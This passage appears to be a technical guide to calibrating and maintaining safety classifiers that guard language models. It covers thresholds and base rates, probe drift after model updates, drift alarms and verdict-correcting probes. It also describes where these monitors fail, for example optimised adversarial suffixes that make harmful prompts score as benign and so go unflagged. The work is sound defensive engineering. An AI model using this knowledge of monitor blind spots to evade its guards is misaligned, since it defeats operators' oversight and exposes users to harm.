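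0DIN sets SusFactor's default threshold at 0.5, where it reports 88% recall and a 9% false-positive rate. 0DIN warns that only about 1 in 11 flags would be correct if 1% of prompts were attacks, so it doesn't consider the default safe for automatic blocking without review. Small changes around 0.5 have little effect because few prompts score in the middle of the range. A very low false-positive rate requires a threshold near 0.99, which greatly reduces recall.

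0DIN suggests labelling at least 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts from the operator's own traffic, and preferably more than 1,000 of each. That is enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 5%, but not to confirm a rate of 0.1%. An operator who wants a rate that low should use 0DIN's procedure to rule out bad thresholds, then count flags in a shadow deployment.

AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a classifier that rates its confidence that content belongs to each of six harmful categories as none, low, medium or high. At high strength, a filter blocks content even if the classifier's confidence is low. Prompts have their own strength setting, according to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*. If medium strength flags 0.05% of a product's traffic and high strength flags 2%, the operator can't choose a rate in between. The setting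 names are also easy to confuse between products, because "high" blocks the most content in Bedrock and the least in OpenGuardrails.

Some services, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, return a severity level, which describes how harmful the content is. A confidence level, by contrast, is the classifier's estimate of how likely the content is to belong to a given category. Changing a severity cut-off therefore changes which harms the product allows, as well as the number of errors.

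OpenAI's moderation endpoint scores content from 0 to 1 in each category. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests using the results to filter content, send requests to reviewers or act against accounts. OpenAI says in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood that content matches a category. An operator still has to correct the scores for the product's own base rate.

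Makers also warn that updates can change scores. 0DIN recommends recalibrating about once a quarter and after every version upgrade. In a third-party copy of its moderation guide, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the endpoint's model, so policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time". A hosted guard's scores may change even when the operator has changed nothing. An operator can catch this by sending the stored benign sample to the guard every week and counting the flags.

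### Frozen thresholds after a model update

A probe reads the activations of the model it protects, so updating that model can change the scores even if the probe stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect for 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a probe on the old model, set a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the new model. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 test cells.

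The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 cells, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in the other seven. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any cell, so the probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before. The benign scores had shifted relative to the threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure.

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
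|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to Instruct | × 17 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | × 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, both base models | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1, both Instruct | × 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5, both Instruct | × 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

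Each change in the second column is the average of the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, which is why the first is 17 instead of 15.

The largest rises in the false-positive rate came from replacing a base model, which only continues text, with a version trained to follow instructions. Few operators would make that change to a live product. Eight of the other updates went from one instruction-tuned model to another, and six of those kept the rate within a factor of two. The two exceptions were ordinary version upgrades, from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Mistral v0.1 to v0.2. An operator therefore can't tell from the type of update whether the threshold is safe.

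The Mistral v0.2 update is probably the most worrying result for safety, because the probe's recall halved. The false-positive rate also fell sharply, so users would have complained less, and an operator who relied on complaints would have thought the guard had improved.

Fine-tuning the protected model can have a similar effect. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model on different datasets and tested a probe at each of several layers. After only 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general dataset, the worst rate was 1.6 times its target. Training the model to behave more safely can therefore make a probe on it block many more legitimate requests.

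Average false-positive rates can also hide a larger increase on hard negatives, which are benign requests that resemble harmful ones. After the change from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged benign prompts from WildGuardMix only 17% more often, but it flagged safe prompts from XSTest about 2.2 times as often. The stored benign sample should therefore include hard negatives as a separate group.

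### Resetting the threshold on stored prompts

To reset the threshold, Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored benign prompts with the updated model and chose the value that flagged 1% of them. In the nine cells where they tested this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. This required no new labels and no changes to the probe.

Those averages cover many random splits. A single reset is less exact because only about ten of the 1,000 prompts determine the threshold. A 0.1% target needs a much larger sample.

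Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall. For the Mistral base model, recall rose from 40% before the update to 79% after it, but only because the threshold had become far too strict. Once Shire and Kim reset it, recall fell to 35%. The operator should therefore also rescore the labelled harmful set. If recall at the old false-positive rate has fallen a lot, the probe needs retraining.

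Counting how many stored prompts score above the old threshold is also a good way to tell whether the threshold needs resetting. Shire and Kim tested this on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. The count detected 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the remaining cases. A check based on AUROC detected only 2% of the cases where the rate had changed this much. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 97% of them but cleared only 54% of the remaining cases, because many changes in the score distribution don't affect the share above the threshold.

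*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining safety classifiers with every model update. It studied classifiers that read a model's embeddings (vectors that represent text) and found that their performance fell sharply once those vectors drifted by 1% to 2%. But the drift was artificial. Shire and Kim tested real updates and found that the classifiers' ranking of inputs hardly changed. Their results support testing after every update, resetting the threshold if the false-positive rate has moved, and retraining only if recall is still too low after the reset. The evidence is thinner for probes on models with many more than 9 billion parameters.

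Changing the protected model doesn't affect a separate guard that reads only users' requests, but it may affect one that reads responses, because the new model may write differently or refuse less often. Rescoring old responses wouldn't reveal this effect, since the guard would give them the same scores as before, so the operator has to collect responses from the new model.

### Why live traffic is a bad reference

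The flag rate depends on the base rate as well as on the guard. Operators who reset the threshold on current traffic to restore the old flag rate can therefore mistake an attack for a faulty guard.

Suppose a guard has 70% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and 0.1% of requests are harmful. It flags 0.17% of traffic. After an update, it flags 0.80%. There are at least two possible explanations:

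- The guard changed, and its false-positive rate rose to 0.73%.
- The guard works as before, but 1% of requests are now harmful.

In the first case, the operator should raise the threshold. In the second, raising it until the guard flags 0.17% of traffic would be a serious mistake. A million requests would include 10,000 harmful ones, but the guard would flag only 1,700 requests in total, so its recall couldn't exceed 17%.

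The opposite error can occur when harmful requests become rarer. If their share falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, restoring a flag rate of 0.17% requires lowering the threshold, which raises the false-positive rate to at least 0.16%.

Shire and Kim measured the problem with samples of 1,000 prompts. They set the new threshold to flag the same share of traffic after the update as the old threshold had flagged before it. When 1% of the prompts were harmful both before and after the update, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target on one of the two datasets, and recall fell to about 20% to 23%.

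Stored benign prompts avoid this confusion because both versions score the same requests, so any difference in scores must come from the guard. Running both versions on the same live requests also keeps the base rate equal. This is a useful additional check, but it shows only whether the versions flag the same number of requests, not whether the flagged requests are benign.

The stored sample must come from the same population as the deployment's benign traffic. Shire and Kim cite another study in which resetting the threshold on benign prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. A sample can also become unrepresentative as a product gains new users. An operator should add a fresh benign sample at each review but keep the old one. The old sample shows whether the guard has changed, and comparing it with the new one shows whether the traffic has changed.

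### Alarms on the score distribution

Some monitoring systems check the whole distribution of scores for any change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests an alarm of this kind on four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The alarm uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. It goes off if the gap between the two distributions is larger than almost all the gaps seen on benign traffic.

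Each test stream contained 500 benign prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful prompts, public jailbreaks or harmful prompts in mixed languages. Leong combined the four classifiers with five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, which made 800 cells. The alarm succeeded in a cell if it went off only after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without one. It succeeded in 694 cells, or 86.8%. With the shorter window, it went off an average of about 40 requests after the change.

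All 800 shifted streams eventually set off the alarm, and the 106 failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. But these changes were extreme, mostly replacing benign prompts with harmful ones, so the harmful share rose from almost zero to almost 100%. In a real deployment, a rise in the harmful share from 0.1% to 1% would be serious, yet it can widen the gap between the distributions by at most 0.9 percentage points. For one classifier in Leong's study, the alarm required a gap of about 19 or 29 points, depending on the reference sample. In a simulation, harmful prompts had to make up about 20% of the traffic before the alarm detected them at least 80% of the time.

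Attacks that make harmful requests look benign to the guard are even harder to detect. Leong tested 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model. The alarm on that classifier's scores failed in 38 of 40 runs because successful attacks scored like benign prompts. No alarm based on a guard's scores can reliably detect such attacks, so finding them requires a second detector or a review of unflagged requests.

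Ordinary variety in traffic also causes false alarms. When Leong mixed benign prompts from several sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on a representative mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

Even that could be too high for a large product. On the main test's benign streams of 500 requests, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. A product with a million requests a day has 2,000 streams of that length, so a 2% rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day. Comparing whole days would be more practical, and the share of requests above the threshold would be a more relevant measure for the guard's decisions.

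Leong also tested an automatic response called conformal adaptation. Conformal prediction gives each item a set of possible labels, which is designed to include the correct one a chosen share of the time, here 90%. After an alarm, the system gives more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new traffic, then recomputes the sets. The method needs no new labels, but it often failed in the tests.

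| Classifier, on paraphrased harmful prompts | Correct label included before the shift | After the shift | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% |

For three of the four classifiers, the method could perfectly separate the old examples from the new ones. It therefore scored every old example as unlike the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight, which left the sets almost unchanged. Reducing the classifiers' internal vectors to 32 dimensions helped Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma on one other kind of shift, but Leong didn't test this on paraphrases.

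The calibration examples were all benign and the new prompts were all harmful, so this was also an unfair test of a method that isn't designed to correct for a change in the mix of labels. But an operator can't rule out such a change when an alarm goes off, so it is safer to label a sample than to let the system adjust itself.

### Fitting an existing guard to a different policy

Changing a threshold can't make a guard apply a rule it hasn't learned. Retraining can, but it takes more work and may make the guard worse at other things. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes an intermediate option that corrects an existing guard's verdicts.

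One method trains two probes on the guard's internal state, using examples labelled under the deployer's policy. The first estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict missed a violation, and the second estimates the probability that an "unsafe" verdict blocked something allowed. If the probability of an error is above 50%, the system reverses the verdict. Separate probes agreed with the policy labels better than one shared probe did in all 60 comparisons.

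Sandoval and Topcu tested the method on three guards and two datasets of prompts with responses. A language model, GPT-5 Nano, supplied the labels by applying a written policy.

| Guard and dataset | Agreement with the policy labels | Missed unsafe items caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
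| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement rose in all six cases, and in three of them the method reduced both kinds of error. In the other three, it caught more unsafe items but also blocked more safe ones. Beaver's false-positive rate on PKU-SafeRLHF rose by 7 percentage points. In a million requests with a base rate of 0.1%, that increase would wrongly block about 70,000 more requests, when only 1,000 are harmful. The 50% rule gives both errors equal weight and uses probabilities calibrated on datasets where harmful items are common. An operator would have to correct the probabilities for the deployment's base rate and choose a different cut-off.

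The method worked well on a rule that was new to two of the guards, Llama Guard 3 and Beaver. The rule forbade the assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the response contained nothing harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the two guards had about 12 points lower recall on this rule than on those they had learned in training. The correction brought recall to within 1.8 points of their recall on the familiar rules.

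But the probes also learn the labeller's mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu found that WildGuard's agreement with human labels on WildGuardMix fell from 98.7% to 95.7% after the correction, even though its agreement with GPT-5 Nano had risen. People should therefore check a sample of the model's labels before training probes on them.

The same probes can raise an alarm when traffic changes and then be retrained. Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes in which a new type of harm gradually entered the traffic of Llama Guard 3. After an alarm, the operator labels 300 items, retrains the probes and tests them on another 300. If the probes fail the test, the operator can label up to three more batches of 300, for a maximum of 1,500 labels. The repair succeeded in 79 episodes. The median number of labels across all 100 episodes was 600.

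The standard for success was loose. Recall and the false-positive rate could each be up to 5 percentage points worse than before the shift, so a guard whose false-positive rate rose from 1% to 6% could pass. Retraining improved recall in only 44 of the 79 successful episodes, and some of the other guards might have passed without retraining.

The label budget also depends on harmful items being common. In a separate detection test, the alarm went off when the new type of harm made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random batch of 300 requests has about a 74% chance of containing no harmful requests. An operator would have to select many of the requests by score or use a labelled harmful set.

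The method requires access to the guard's internal state, which hosted products usually don't provide. With only the guard's score, the probes caught 22% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard 3 missed on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 70% with full access. Both datasets are in English and contain only single exchanges. The method is most promising for an operator who hosts an open guard, has a stable written policy and can label thousands of examples for the initial training.

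### Finding the cause of a problem

In this table, "stored prompts" are the trusted benign sample from the original calibration.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard flags more traffic and more of the stored prompts | An update changed the scores | Score the stored prompts with the old and new versions | Reset the threshold on the stored prompts, then check recall |
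| The guard flags less traffic and fewer of the stored prompts | An update made the guard more lenient | Score the labelled harmful set | Lower the threshold, or retrain if recall stays low |
| The flag rate rises, stored prompts are unchanged, and most of the extra flags are correct | An attack or a higher base rate | Label a sample of flags and count the accounts behind them | Keep or lower the threshold, and act against the accounts |
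| The flag rate rises, stored prompts are unchanged, and most of the extra flags are wrong | New users, subjects or languages | Compare false-positive rates by domain and language | Use a separate threshold, verified access or retraining |
| The flag rate is steady, but reviewers disagree with more of the decisions | The policy or the reviewers' reading of it changed | Relabel old examples under the current policy | Update the policy text, retrain the guard or correct its verdicts |
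| The flag rate is steady, but reviewers find more harm in unflagged traffic | Attackers adapted, or a new type of harm appeared | Review unflagged requests and run a second detector | Add the new examples to the training data |
| The false-positive rate is on target, but recall has fallen | Harmful and benign scores overlap more | Compare recall at the same false-positive rate before and after | Retrain the guard or add a second stage |
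| Only long prompts have unusual error rates | Truncation, or a score that depends on length | Group the results by prompt length | Fix the input format, change the probe or set a threshold for long prompts |
| A small change in the threshold has no effect or a very large one | Many requests have the same score | Count the distinct scores near the threshold | Read scores from the logits, average several runs or change the guard |
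| Score alarms go off often, but reviews find nothing wrong | The alarm's reference sample is too uniform | Test the alarm on several ordinary days | Reset the alarm on representative traffic |
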